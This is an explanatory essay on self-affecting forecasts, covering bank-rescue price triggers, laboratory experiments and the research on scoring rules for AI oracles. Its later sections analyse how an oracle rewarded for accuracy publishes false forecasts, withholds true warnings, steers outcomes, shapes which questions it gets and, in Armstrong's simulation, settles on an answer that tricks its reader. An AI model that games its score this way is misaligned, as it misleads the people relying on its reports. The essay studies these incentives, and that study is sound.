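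The regulator could instead promise in advance to follow a rule based on the price. For example, it might always rescue a bank at $60 or less, never at $90 or more, and with a probability that falls evenly in between. The weak bank would then trade at $65, with a five-in-six chance of rescue, and the healthy bank at $80, with a one-in-three chance. Every bank has a different, accurate price, so anyone can work out how weak it is. But the regulator has to follow its rule even when the price reveals the right choice, so it will sometimes abandon a weak bank or rescue a healthy one. Bond and colleagues prove that any rule based only on the price leads to some mistakes like these. If the regulator treated every bank correctly, each bank worth between $30 and $60 would have the same price as a bank worth $30 more, so the regulator has to treat at least one of the two incorrectly some of the time.

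All of these remedies assume that traders already know what the bank is worth. Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* that a government that learns from prices may weaken traders' incentive to act on what they know. Suppose the shares trade at $65 and a trader discovers that the bank is worth only $40. She borrows shares and sells them, planning to buy them back more cheaply. If her selling pushes the price below $60, the regulator rescues the bank and she has to buy the shares back at $70, losing $5 a share even though she was right about the bank.

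### Testing price triggers in the laboratory

A theorem that no accurate price exists doesn't predict what traders will do. In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested how traders behave, using 424 students in 34 sessions at Virginia Commonwealth University. Contingent capital is a type of bank bond that converts into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Conversion removes debt when the bank most needs relief, and some economists wanted a fall in the share price to trigger it.

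In each session, ten students traded an asset with a fundamental value that changed every round and lay between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Six of them valued it at the full amount and four at 60 cents less, which gave them a reason to trade. In some sessions a conversion added $2 to the value of the asset, and in others it subtracted $2. The experiment compared three ways of deciding on a conversion:

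- a fixed trigger, which converted automatically if the median price was below $5
- student regulators, who saw the median price but not the fundamental value, and earned money for converting only when that value was below $5
- student regulators who also saw the price of a ticket that paid $1 if a conversion took place

When a conversion added $2, the fixed trigger created the same problem as in the bank example. An asset worth $3.50 would be worth $5.50 after a conversion, so no price was accurate. In theory, this should happen for all values from $3 up to $5. Prices were much less accurate throughout that range than in rounds without conversions. The average error rose by 86 cents for values from $3.00 to $4.39 and by $1.41 for values from $4.40 to $4.99.

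Most wrong decisions, however, occurred in the upper part of the range. Between $4.40 and $4.99, the trigger failed to convert the asset in 58% of cases. Below $4.40, prices usually stayed under $5 and the conversion went ahead. Davis and colleagues point out that traders had a reason to keep the price low, since a price above $5 would cost them the extra $2. The market price was therefore often inaccurate but still led to the right action, much like the hydrologist's forecast of 0.8.

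When regulators replaced the trigger, errors spread over a wider range, as the theory predicts. The regulators made the wrong decision in 34% of cases between $4.40 and $4.99 and in 50% of cases between $5.00 and $5.59, often because they saw a price slightly above $5 and assumed that the asset was weak and the price already reflected an expected conversion.

The prediction market helped less than Bond and colleagues' theorem implies. It made prices more accurate and reduced regulators' errors over most of the range. But for values between $5.00 and $5.59, where regulators made the most mistakes, the average ticket price was 52 cents. Regulators could learn almost nothing from that price, and they were wrong as often as before. The traders had to guess the decisions of regulators who were looking to them for guidance.

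When a conversion subtracted $2 from the asset's value, the fixed trigger produced self-fulfilling warnings. An asset worth $5.50 could correctly trade at $5.50 if nobody expected a conversion, or at $3.50 if everybody did. For values between $5.00 and $5.59, the trigger caused an unnecessary conversion in 67% of cases.

A later experiment with 234 students tested whether private information helps regulators. The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes one version in which each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the true value. Traders tended to behave as if the regulators always knew it, so regulators who didn't know it often misread the price. When a conversion added value, these mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information, and the fixed trigger did better than the regulators. Regulators made fewer errors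 than the trigger when a conversion reduced value.

This is consistent with Bond and colleagues' main result, which requires the regulator to have a reliable estimate, because here the regulator knows nothing beyond the price half the time. It suggests that traders also need to know how much the regulator knows. The players were students competing for small sums, and real banks offer no direct comparison, since every bond of this type issued by 2018 used accounting figures as its trigger. Some indirect evidence suggests that real investors price in official action. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study which found that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price after examiners gave them unexpectedly poor ratings. Bad news can apparently raise the price of a bank's debt if investors think it will make supervisors step in.

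### The cost of being heeded

Traders who correctly expect a rescue make money from it, but forecasters who publish warnings under their own names depend on their reputations, which can suffer when people heed the warnings. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox: the more people trust a warning, the less credit its author gets once the danger has passed. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he describes a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an exaggerated prediction of a disaster that never happened, even though the Montreal Protocol had helped prevent it.

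In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the legal scholar Saul Levmore (2026) describes Tabarrok's argument that politicians who expect their warnings to look false afterwards may spend too little on precautions.

The flood example shows how this could happen. Suppose the town's residents give equal weight to the hydrologist, who puts the unheeded risk at 0.8, and the sceptic, who puts it at 0.2. Their own estimate is then 0.5, just high enough for them to reinforce the levee. The spring is dry. This is no evidence against the hydrologist, because the levee was reinforced, but suppose the residents forget that and count the dry spring as four-to-one evidence for the sceptic. Their estimate of the risk falls to 0.32. If the levee needs the same work next year, they will ignore the same warning, and the town will probably flood. A flood would bring their estimate back to 0.5, and they would heed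 the warning again.

Levmore finds the argument plausible but gives several reasons to doubt that officials regularly take too few precautions as a result. One is that a politician who fails to prepare for a disaster that then happens may lose office. Similarly, if the hydrologist warns the town and it listens, there is a 90% chance of a dry spring, after which some people may call her an alarmist. If she reassures the town, there is an 80% chance of a flood, for which everyone will blame her.

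This fear of blame is weaker when disasters are rare. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a mayor who does nothing during a four-year term has about a 96% chance of leaving office before it happens. Levmore accepts that politicians may neglect distant risks, but points out that short terms are enough to explain this without any paradox. A ship's captain who takes a long route around icebergs may also get more complaints about arriving late than thanks for arriving safely, and may take fewer precautions next time. This happens because passengers can't judge the risk. It doesn't involve a self-defeating forecast, since icebergs don't react to warnings.

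People may also value the precaution for its own sake. In Levmore's example, a teacher warns a student that she is likely to fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes, and may well thank the teacher because she has learned something. A levee has much less value apart from the flooding it prevents.

Warnings can also lead to too many precautions. If a politician warns that a neighbouring country is preparing for war and persuades her own country to arm, the neighbour may arm in response. She then looks wise for predicting the threat, even if her warning helped create it. Levmore concludes that it is hard to say whether politicians' warnings lead to too much preparation or too little.

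If the problem is too little precaution, Levmore suggests borrowing to pay for more and having the people who benefit later repay the loan, much as tolls can repay the cost of a bridge. This would make it easier for officials to approve a levee, but it would do little for the hydrologist's reputation, since residents who have never seen a flood may resent repaying the loan.

Levmore also describes how a famous investor's warning could defeat itself. Suppose Warren Buffett announces that private equity, the business of investing in companies whose shares are not publicly traded, is overpriced. Investors who trust him withdraw their money. Private equity firms then have less to spend, so they buy only the most promising companies and earn higher returns than before. Buffett looks mistaken, even if he was right about what returns would have been without his warning. Levmore admits that this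 would be hard to test in real markets, but expects investors to learn the pattern if it repeats often enough. Politicians and ship's captains face disasters too rarely for their audiences to learn in the same way.

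## What does an oracle rewarded for accuracy say when its warning would avert the disaster?

A hydrologist who cares about a town may accept a bad score and some damage to her reputation if her warning prevents a flood, but an oracle rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to accept a bad score. Suppose an oracle knows *a*, *b* and *t*, foresees exactly how the town will respond to any published probability, and publishes the one with the lowest expected Brier loss. Whether developers would end up with such an oracle depends on how they train it, but the example shows which answers the score rewards.

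A town with a threshold of 0.3 reinforces its levee if the oracle publishes 0.30. The risk then drops to 0.1, and the oracle's expected loss is (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13. A higher number would also get the levee reinforced, but the expected loss would be larger because the number would be further from 0.1. If the oracle publishes a number just under 0.30, the town does nothing, the risk stays at 0.8, and the expected loss is about (0.3 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.41. So the oracle publishes 0.30, the smallest number that gets the levee reinforced.

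If the threshold is 0.6, publishing 0.60 gives an expected squared error of (0.6 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.34, while publishing just below it gives about (0.6 − 0.8)² + 0.16 = 0.20. The oracle therefore publishes about 0.59, the town leaves its levee alone, and the flood risk stays at 0.8.

The levee would have made the spring easier to predict, since the unpredictable part of the loss is 0.09 with the work and 0.16 without it. This favours a warning, but 0.60 is much further from 0.1 than 0.59 is from 0.8, and that difference matters more.

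| Action threshold | Lowest loss if the town acts | Lowest loss if it does not | Best report | Flood risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.20 | just under 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

### The one-half rule

When the threshold lies between *b* and *a*, the oracle's two best options are practically the same number, *t*. They differ only in what the town does next. If the true probability is *q*, the expected loss from publishing *t* is

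*q*(1 − *t*)² + (1 − *q*)*t*² = *t*² + *q*(1 − 2*t*).

Here *q* is *b* if the town acts and *a* if it doesn't. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the extra cost of triggering prevention:

(*a* − *b*)(2*t* − 1).

This is negative when *t* is below 0.5 and positive when it is above. The oracle therefore triggers prevention only if the town acts on probabilities below 0.5. When *t* is exactly 0.5, it publishes 0.50, because any lower number is slightly further from 0.8. The rule is a calculation for the flood example, not a published theorem.

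An oracle that publishes about 0.6 loses 0.16 if the town floods and 0.36 if it stays dry, so it scores better on average when a flood is likely. One that publishes 0.3 loses 0.49 after a flood and 0.09 after a dry spring, so it scores better on average when a flood is unlikely. The size of *a* − *b* affects how much the oracle gains, but not which outcome gives it the better score. In the town with a threshold of 0.6, the more the reinforcement would help, the more the oracle gains from a forecast that leaves the levee as it is.

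The formula does not include the number of lives at risk, but that number can still matter indirectly, because people with more to lose usually act on smaller probabilities. If the town with a threshold of 0.6 sets it by comparing the cost of reinforcing the levee with $100 million of flood damage, the work costs $52.5 million. If a flood would do $200 million of damage instead, the threshold for the same work is 0.3, and the oracle warns. With $100 million at risk, the oracle gets the levee reinforced if the work costs up to $43.75 million. An oracle that publishes only stable forecasts does so only if the work costs up to $8.75 million, so the town does better with one that exaggerates. But the work is worth doing at any cost up to $70 million, and above $43.75 million the oracle does not get it done and leaves the town to flood.

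Institutions with fixed thresholds don't have even this indirect protection. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Hudson notes that the optimal prediction is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the extra care and causes the highest mortality. The one-half rule gives the same answer. A report of 70% has an expected loss of 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a report just above it.

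Changing to the other common scoring rule doesn't help. The logarithmic score charges a forecaster −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, and developers use a version of it to train language models. The extra cost of triggering prevention is then

(*a* − *b*) ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)),

which also changes sign at one half. With a threshold of 0.6, warning costs about 0.88 and staying just below costs 0.59. Any scoring rule that treats "flood" and "no flood" symmetrically has the same turning point.

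### Unable and unwilling

In the towns with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, any number the oracle publishes will be false, so the score only determines which false number it picks. In other cases, a true number exists, but the oracle picks a false one because that scores better.

Suppose a town's flood risk is 0.40 if it does nothing and 0.05 if it reinforces its levee, which it does when the forecast is at least 0.45. A forecast of 0.40 is stable because the town hears it and does nothing, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the oracle publishes 0.45, the town reinforces its levee, and the expected loss is (0.45 − 0.05)² + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.2075. The oracle therefore publishes 0.45 because its expected loss is lower, even though the forecast is false.

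The oracle's warning makes the town safer, but it may also lead the town to overpay. If the town chose its threshold by comparing costs, and $100 million of damage is at risk, the levee work costs about $39.4 million and prevents only $35 million of expected damage. The town would have done better to leave the levee alone.

Even when a stable warning exists, an oracle rewarded for accuracy may not give it. Suppose the risk is 0.9 if people do nothing and 0.6 if they take the best available precaution, which they do only when the forecast is at least 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 is honest and gets the precaution taken, but its expected loss is 0.24. A forecast just under 0.6 leaves the risk at 0.9, yet its expected loss is only about 0.18. The oracle therefore withholds a warning that would have been true and useful.

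### How often is the best answer a true one?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the general question of whether an expert who maximises a proper score will choose a stable forecast, which they count as honest. In their model the expert, human or AI, knows how the world responds to each forecast, while the person asking doesn't. They found that the expert almost never chooses a stable forecast.

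For the Brier loss, a short calculation shows why. The expected loss is *p*² + *r*(*p*)(1 − 2*p*). If *r* is smooth and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives

*p* − *r*(*p*) = *r*′(*p*)(*p* − ½),

where *r*′(*p*) is the slope of the response. The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if people's response is flat at that point or the forecast happens to be exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version for every twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes: if one draws a smooth response at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the chance that a report strictly between 0 and 1 is both stable and best is zero.

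The problem also remains when the response is gentle enough to leave only one stable forecast. Their proof starts from a world where every forecast comes true, so the expert can choose freely among them, and some extreme forecasts score better than a middling one. The proof then changes the response very slightly so that only the middling forecast is still exactly true. The extreme forecast is now a little false, but it still scores better.

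The error may be tiny. For the uncertain council, which reinforces the levee with a probability equal to the published number, the stable forecast is 0.471 and the best report is 0.479. The two are close because the stable forecast is near one half. If a similar council faces an unheeded risk of 0.25 that reinforcing the levee would eliminate, the stable forecast is 0.20, but the oracle publishes 0.25 and the resulting risk is about 0.19. If the unheeded risk is 1 and reinforcement only lowers it to 0.75, the stable forecast is 0.80, but the oracle publishes 0.75 and the resulting risk is about 0.81. The oracle therefore overstates the risk when a flood is unlikely and understates it when a flood is likely, much as it does with a threshold.

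Self-fulfilling forecasts instead give the oracle an incentive to report probabilities further from one half. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Given how readers respond, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all stable. Applying the Brier loss to their response function gives a best report of 1, after which the probability of a run is about 0.95. The expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest report of 0.1 or 0.9.

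### How large can the error be?

Under the Brier loss, the report's error is at most *L* times its distance from one half, where *L* is the steepest slope of the response. The report is therefore within *L*/2 of the true probability and, if *L* is below 1, within *L*/(2(1 − *L*)) of the stable forecast. The bounds for the logarithmic score are less than half as large.

The second limit becomes useless as *L* approaches 1. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues' supplementary proofs, the response has a slope of 0.97 over most of its range and a single stable forecast of 0.8. If the oracle reports 0, the event happens only 2.4% of the time and the expected loss is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for an honest report of 0.8. The best report is therefore 0, which is within 2.4 percentage points of the event's actual probability but as far as possible from the stable forecast.

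They also ran simulations with the Brier score. With two outcomes and linear responses, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to one half. Even a slope of 0.2 can make the report with the highest expected score wrong by ten percentage points. If the stable forecast is 0.125, for example, the oracle reports 0 and the true probability is 0.1. All the slopes were between 0 and 1, so this simulation covered only cases where forecasting an outcome as more likely makes it more likely. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses, of which 948 finished in time. The average error was 0.100 and the median 0.076, measured as the straight-line distance between the five published probabilities and the five true ones. The theoretical limits were usually far above the actual errors.

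These limits assume a smooth response, so they don't apply to a town with a threshold, where the response jumps. Oesterheld and colleagues leave such responses to future work. A steep slope gives some idea of what happens at a threshold. The steep council, which goes from never acting at a forecast of 0.4 to always acting at 0.5, has a slope of 7 in between. The limit on the error is therefore 3.5, which rules out nothing because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. The highest-scoring report is about 0.47, which makes the true risk about 0.29. The stable forecast would have been 0.45.

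### Better scoring rules

With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit *L* on the steepness of the slope can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential scoring rule, which gives a forecast of probability *p* a score of e^(*Kp*)(1/*K* + 1 − *p*) if the event happens and e^(*Kp*)(1/*K* − *p*) if it doesn't. The error in *p* is then at most *L*/*K*. If *L* is 0.7, setting *K* to 70 keeps the forecast within 0.01 of the true probability.

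But with *K* at 70, the same small error lowers the oracle's score about 1,100 times as much at 0.6 as at 0.5. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to be precise in one part of the scale and imprecise elsewhere, and nobody could sensibly pay a human expert this way. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has the same drawback, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. One step of the proof uses a response that is 1 for low forecasts, 0 for high ones and very steep in between, much like the response of a town with a threshold.

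The exponential rule also rewards an honest forecast of a likely event more than one of an unlikely event. If the event is a flood and there are several stable forecasts, the oracle will prefer the one with the highest flood risk. The designer would do better to ask for the probability of a dry spring.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given limit on its slope. Suppose the oracle gives probabilities for no flood, a minor flood and a major flood. Under any scoring rule, there are curves of different forecasts that would all earn the same expected score if they were true. The proof constructs a response in which moving the report along such a curve shifts the real probabilities in a direction that raises the oracle's expected score. The error this proves unavoidable is only about 0.013 times the slope when the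 slope is small, so this result alone is no reason to distrust an oracle with little influence.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds a fine for misreporting to the expert's score. Suppose a forecast pulls the probability a quarter of the way towards itself, and the stable forecast is 0.3. Without a fine, the Brier score leads the expert to report 0.2. A fine equal to the squared distance from 0.3 raises the report to about 0.27, and one ten times as large raises it to about 0.295. Chan proves that no fine of this type makes honesty optimal under any strictly proper scoring rule, except when the honest answer is 0, 0.5 or 1. Replacing the score with a fixed salary and keeping the fine does make honesty optimal. But whoever sets the fine needs some idea of the true probability, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

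A designer could also include lives in the score, for instance by adding a fixed penalty of 1 to the Brier loss whenever the town floods. A forecaster with no influence over the river would still do best by being honest, so the rule remains proper. In the town with a threshold of 0.6, the expected loss would now be 0.34 + 0.1 = 0.44 for warning and 0.20 + 0.8 = 1.00 for staying quiet, so the oracle would warn. But it would also warn a town with the same threshold where the levee only lowers the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, because an honest forecast of 0.30 would have an expected loss of 0.51 there and a false forecast of 0.60 only 0.44. With $100 million of damage at risk, that town would spend $40 million to prevent $20 million of expected damage.

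The designer could try a smaller penalty, but would then have to decide how much the oracle should mislead people for their own good. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes make a similar point about oracles that can choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts. Getting an oracle to choose the forecast that is best for humanity raises the problem of specifying human values, which people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

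Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error term of the Brier loss, (*p* − *q*)², so that a true forecast has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Nobody observes *q*, but two outcomes of the same forecast are enough to estimate this term without bias. Suppose two identical towns receive the forecast *p* and flood independently, and let each *y* be 1 for a flood and 0 for a dry spring. The product of the two differences, (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂), equals (*p* − *q*)² on average. A single town in a single spring provides only one outcome, which is too few for this estimate.

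This method removes an oracle's unwillingness to be accurate, but it doesn't help when the oracle can't be accurate. In the town with a threshold of 0.5, publishing 0.50 gives an error of 0.4, while publishing a number just below it gives an error of about 0.3. An oracle scored purely on its error would therefore not warn the town, which would probably flood. The oracle now stops warning when the threshold exceeds 0.45, halfway between *a* and *b*, instead of 0.5, so towns with thresholds from just above 0.45 up to 0.5 lose the warning they would have received under the ordinary Brier loss.

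### Oracles that can decline to answer

An oracle with no true answer could be allowed to stay silent, and whether it does depends on the penalty for silence. With no penalty, it never answers, because every answer has a positive expected loss. With a penalty of 0.25, which equals the loss from always saying 0.5, it always answers the original flood question, because its best report never has a higher expected loss than that. With a penalty of 0.16, it answers towns with thresholds up to about 0.36 and stays silent for most of the others. If the towns treat silence as no news, those with thresholds between 0.36 and 0.5 lose a false but useful warning.

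Human forecasters have the same incentive even when they can't affect the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examine websites where volunteers compete to predict world events. They prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip some questions even when she knows the exact probability. If her average so far is 0.16, answering any question with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 can be expected to raise it. Such a forecaster could have an excellent record without giving any forecasts about the dangers that are hardest to predict.

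Work on abstention in current AI systems mostly addresses a different problem. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *I-CALM* that common ways of scoring language models reward answering over admitting uncertainty. They use factual questions with checkable answers to study whether it helps to tell the model in the prompt how it will be rewarded for answering or abstaining. A model that abstains on these questions does so because it doesn't know the answer. The flood oracle has no true number to publish even though it knows everything about the river and the town.

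Silence has one advantage over a number because it can't be false. Suppose the town with a threshold of 0.5 learns that the oracle declines to answer only when no forecast would stay true. The town can then infer from silence that doing nothing would be dangerous, since otherwise the oracle would have published a low number. If the town reinforces its levee whenever the oracle is silent, it gets a warning without anyone saying anything untrue. This works only if the oracle has no other reason to be silent. If it also declines when its gauges are broken or when an answer would hurt its average, the town cannot tell what the silence means.

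An oracle that optimises its score over many questions may also have an incentive to influence what people ask. Rubi and Johannes compare an oracle that maximises its total accuracy, which benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, with one that minimises its total inaccuracy, which benefits from not being asked anything. Both might give a worse answer now to get the questions they score best on later. In the town with a threshold of 0.3, every spring adds at least 0.13 to the oracle's total loss, whatever number it gives. The second oracle would gain from any answer that made the town stop asking, provided that answer added less to its loss than the springs it avoided would have.

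## Does the way an oracle is trained change what it says?

To minimise its expected loss, an oracle must account for how the town would respond to every number it might publish. Few forecasting systems do. Developers usually fit a model to past outcomes, publish its forecasts, and refit it when new outcomes arrive. This procedure treats the flood rate as a fact about the river alone, even if the forecasts helped to produce it.

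If a hundred identical towns receive the same forecast each spring, developers can measure a flood rate. As before, the flood risk is 0.8 without levee work and 0.1 with it, and towns act when the forecast is above 0.3. The levee work lasts one season. In the first year, the model has been trained only on springs without warnings, so it forecasts 0.8. The towns reinforce their levees, and about ten of them flood. The developers refit the model to that result, and it forecasts 0.1. Nobody acts, and about eighty towns flood. The next forecast is 0.8 again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The hydrologist could work through the same cycle in her head, but the developers refit the model only after each season's actual floods.

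A model fitted to the average of all past springs instead makes forecasts that settle near the threshold of 0.3. If each year's flood rate is exactly as expected, its forecasts begin 0.80, 0.45, 0.33, 0.28, 0.38, 0.33, 0.30, 0.28, and the swings get smaller as the record grows. The towns act when the forecast is 0.3 or more, which lowers the average, and do nothing when it is below 0.3, which raises it. Over time, the model gives warnings in about five springs out of seven, and floods hit 30% of towns on average. The randomised calibrated forecasts had the same pattern, but nobody designed this model to randomise.

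The table compares these two models with the oracle that knows the towns' response and minimises its expected loss.

| How it chooses a forecast | Flood rate, *t* = 0.3 | Brier loss, *t* = 0.3 | Flood rate, *t* = 0.6 | Brier loss, *t* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last spring's flood rate | 45% | 0.62 | 45% | 0.62 |
| average of all past springs | 30% | 0.21 | 60% | 0.24 |
| lowest expected loss | 10% | 0.13 | 80% | 0.20 |

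With a threshold of 0.3, the more accurate forecaster is also better for the towns. At 0.6 the order is reversed, and the least accurate model prevents the most floods because it gives a strong warning every second year.

### When retraining settles down

The uncertain council is much easier to learn about. A model refitted each year repeats the hydrologist's series of corrections (0.80, 0.24, 0.63, 0.36 and so on) and settles near the stable forecast of 0.47.

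Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this happens. In their procedure, repeated risk minimisation, developers deploy a model, collect the data that result, find the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploy that one. They proved that the procedure converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least some amount γ everywhere.
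- The slope of the loss changes smoothly, at a rate of at most β.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If a change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε, then ε must be less than γ/β.

For a single probability and the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the largest absolute slope of the response function, so retraining converges if that slope is less than 1. For the uncertain council, it is 0.7. Starting from a forecast of 0.80, the general formula gives an upper limit of 12 retrainings to get within 0.01 of the stable forecast, but 10 are enough here.

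Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, which is equivalent to the flood with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the retrained model's forecast alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the same three conditions for this procedure.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. For the steep council, a model refitted to the latest spring never settles, but one that averages all past springs reaches the stable forecast of 0.45. In a town with a threshold of 0.3, no forecast is stable, however much data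 the developers keep.

Where retraining does converge, it finds the stable forecast, not the one with the best score. The difference is trivial for the uncertain council, but it matters more for the people who act only on forecasts of at least 0.6 and whose precaution lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.6. The oracle that minimised its expected loss did not give them the true warning of 0.6. A retrained model first forecasts 0.9, the people act, the observed rate is 0.6, and the model then forecasts 0.6. If sampling error gives a rate of 0.59, the people stop acting for a year, the rate jumps to 0.9, and the model warns them again. Retraining doesn't account for the forecast's influence on the outcome, so it can't lead the model to a lower number that would score better. This helps here because the lower number would leave the people without a warning.

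### Three simulated oracles

If several forecasts would each come true if published, retraining may settle on a bad one. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, simulated oracles that publish a number between −5 and 5. Their loss is the squared difference between that number and an outcome that partly depends on it. Two answers, −2 and 4, each match the average outcome they lead to. But outcomes vary so much after an answer of 4 that its expected loss is 16, compared with 1 for −2.

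The first design, which Armstrong called "deluded", doesn't model its influence. It starts with a random number, then publishes the average of all outcomes so far. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, it settled at 4 in 69.3% of runs. In the other 30.7%, it fell to the limit of −5 and stayed there, with a loss of 9. It never settled at −2, and its loss was lower during learning than afterward.

The other two designs learned by trial and error. The low-bandwidth oracle could publish only the eleven whole numbers. It spent 1,000 rounds trying them all and the remaining 9,000 repeating whichever had the lowest average loss. It settled on −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1, but only −2 is accurate on average. The outcome after an answer of −3 is always −4, so that answer is always too high by 1.

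The high-bandwidth oracle could choose from 101 numbers spaced 0.1 apart. This let it find −2.5, which has a loss of only 0.25. But Armstrong had also set the loss to zero in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent an answer that cheats, such as by tricking its reader. Once the oracle found 2.5, it published nothing else for the rest of the run. The low-bandwidth oracle avoided this answer only because 2.5 wasn't on its list.

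Armstrong drew the response curve to produce these behaviours, so the percentages don't show how often real systems would do the same. The useful comparison is between ways of learning. The two designs that tried out answers and kept the best one fully accounted for their influence on the outcome, although neither contained a description of it.

### When does a predictor start to steer?

The same contrast appears in the mathematics of the Brier loss. If people respond smoothly, the slope of the expected loss at a forecast of *p* is

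2(*p* − *r*(*p*)) + *r*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The first term pulls the forecast toward what happens. The second accounts for the forecast's own effect on what happens. Standard training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its error, treats each outcome as fixed. It therefore uses only the first term and can settle only where *p* = *r*(*p*). A predictor begins to steer outcomes when its training also responds to the second term.

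Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, looked for changes in training that have this effect. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and a developer may not know it exists.

In their first test, a model has to predict two random numbers that are each zero on average, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it much easier to predict. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations,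 the models often learned to predict more than 0.5, even though that was a worse forecast. A model that had made its own next round easier scored better when the models were compared, so the procedure copied it.

The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. The agents were supposed to maximise only their immediate reward, which means never cooperating, but population-based training again often led them to cooperate. Q-learning, a simpler method that uses no population and keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and it wrongly attributes the higher reward to its current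 move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices change what readers like and which readers stay. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed readers faster. It also changed them more than an ordinarily trained recommender of equal accuracy, but only above 60% accuracy. The influence on readers was built into the simulation, so the results don't measure how much real recommenders change people. They do suggest that a routine change in training can make a system exploit an influence it already has.

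Suppose each of the hundred towns has its own flood model, and the threshold is 0.6. Some models happen to publish 0.60 and others 0.59. Towns with a forecast of 0.60 reinforce their levees, and towns with a forecast of 0.59 are left to flood. But the models that published 0.59 have the lower average loss, so if the developers keep the models with the best records, they will keep the ones that don't warn. This selection follows the one-half rule, even though the models don't compute it and the developers didn't intend it.

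Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its influence. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two tests, except in some cases with small populations, but it did not work well in the recommender. It wouldn't help with the flood models either, because their forecasts change the outcome in the same spring they are scored. A model that publishes 0.59 would still gain from the flood in whichever town it has been moved to.

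### The Predict-O-Matic

Researchers have also argued about whether a predictor would steer without this kind of selection. Much of that argument began with a short story by Abram Demski about the Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting machine built only to be accurate. Its forecasts still affect the world, so a prediction that stocks will rise makes them rise.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that the Predict-O-Matic would produce self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a box called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but the machine would have no reason to treat that box as itself. People learn about their own brains by observation, and a machine would have to learn about itself in the same way. The post offered $100 for a convincing account of how such a machine could still go wrong.

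One commenter, evhub, answered that training favours simple models. A predictor already contains machinery for making forecasts, so it could save space by reusing that machinery to represent the forecaster in its model of the world. It would then, in effect, recognise itself. John_Maxwell was not persuaded, because most training data contain nothing about the system being trained. Lukas Finnveden thought the outcome depended on the data. If a model's predictions affect the data that developers score it on, training will favour any model that happens to make self-fulfilling predictions. If developers train the model only on data it cannot affect, and then freeze it, it probably won't behave that way.

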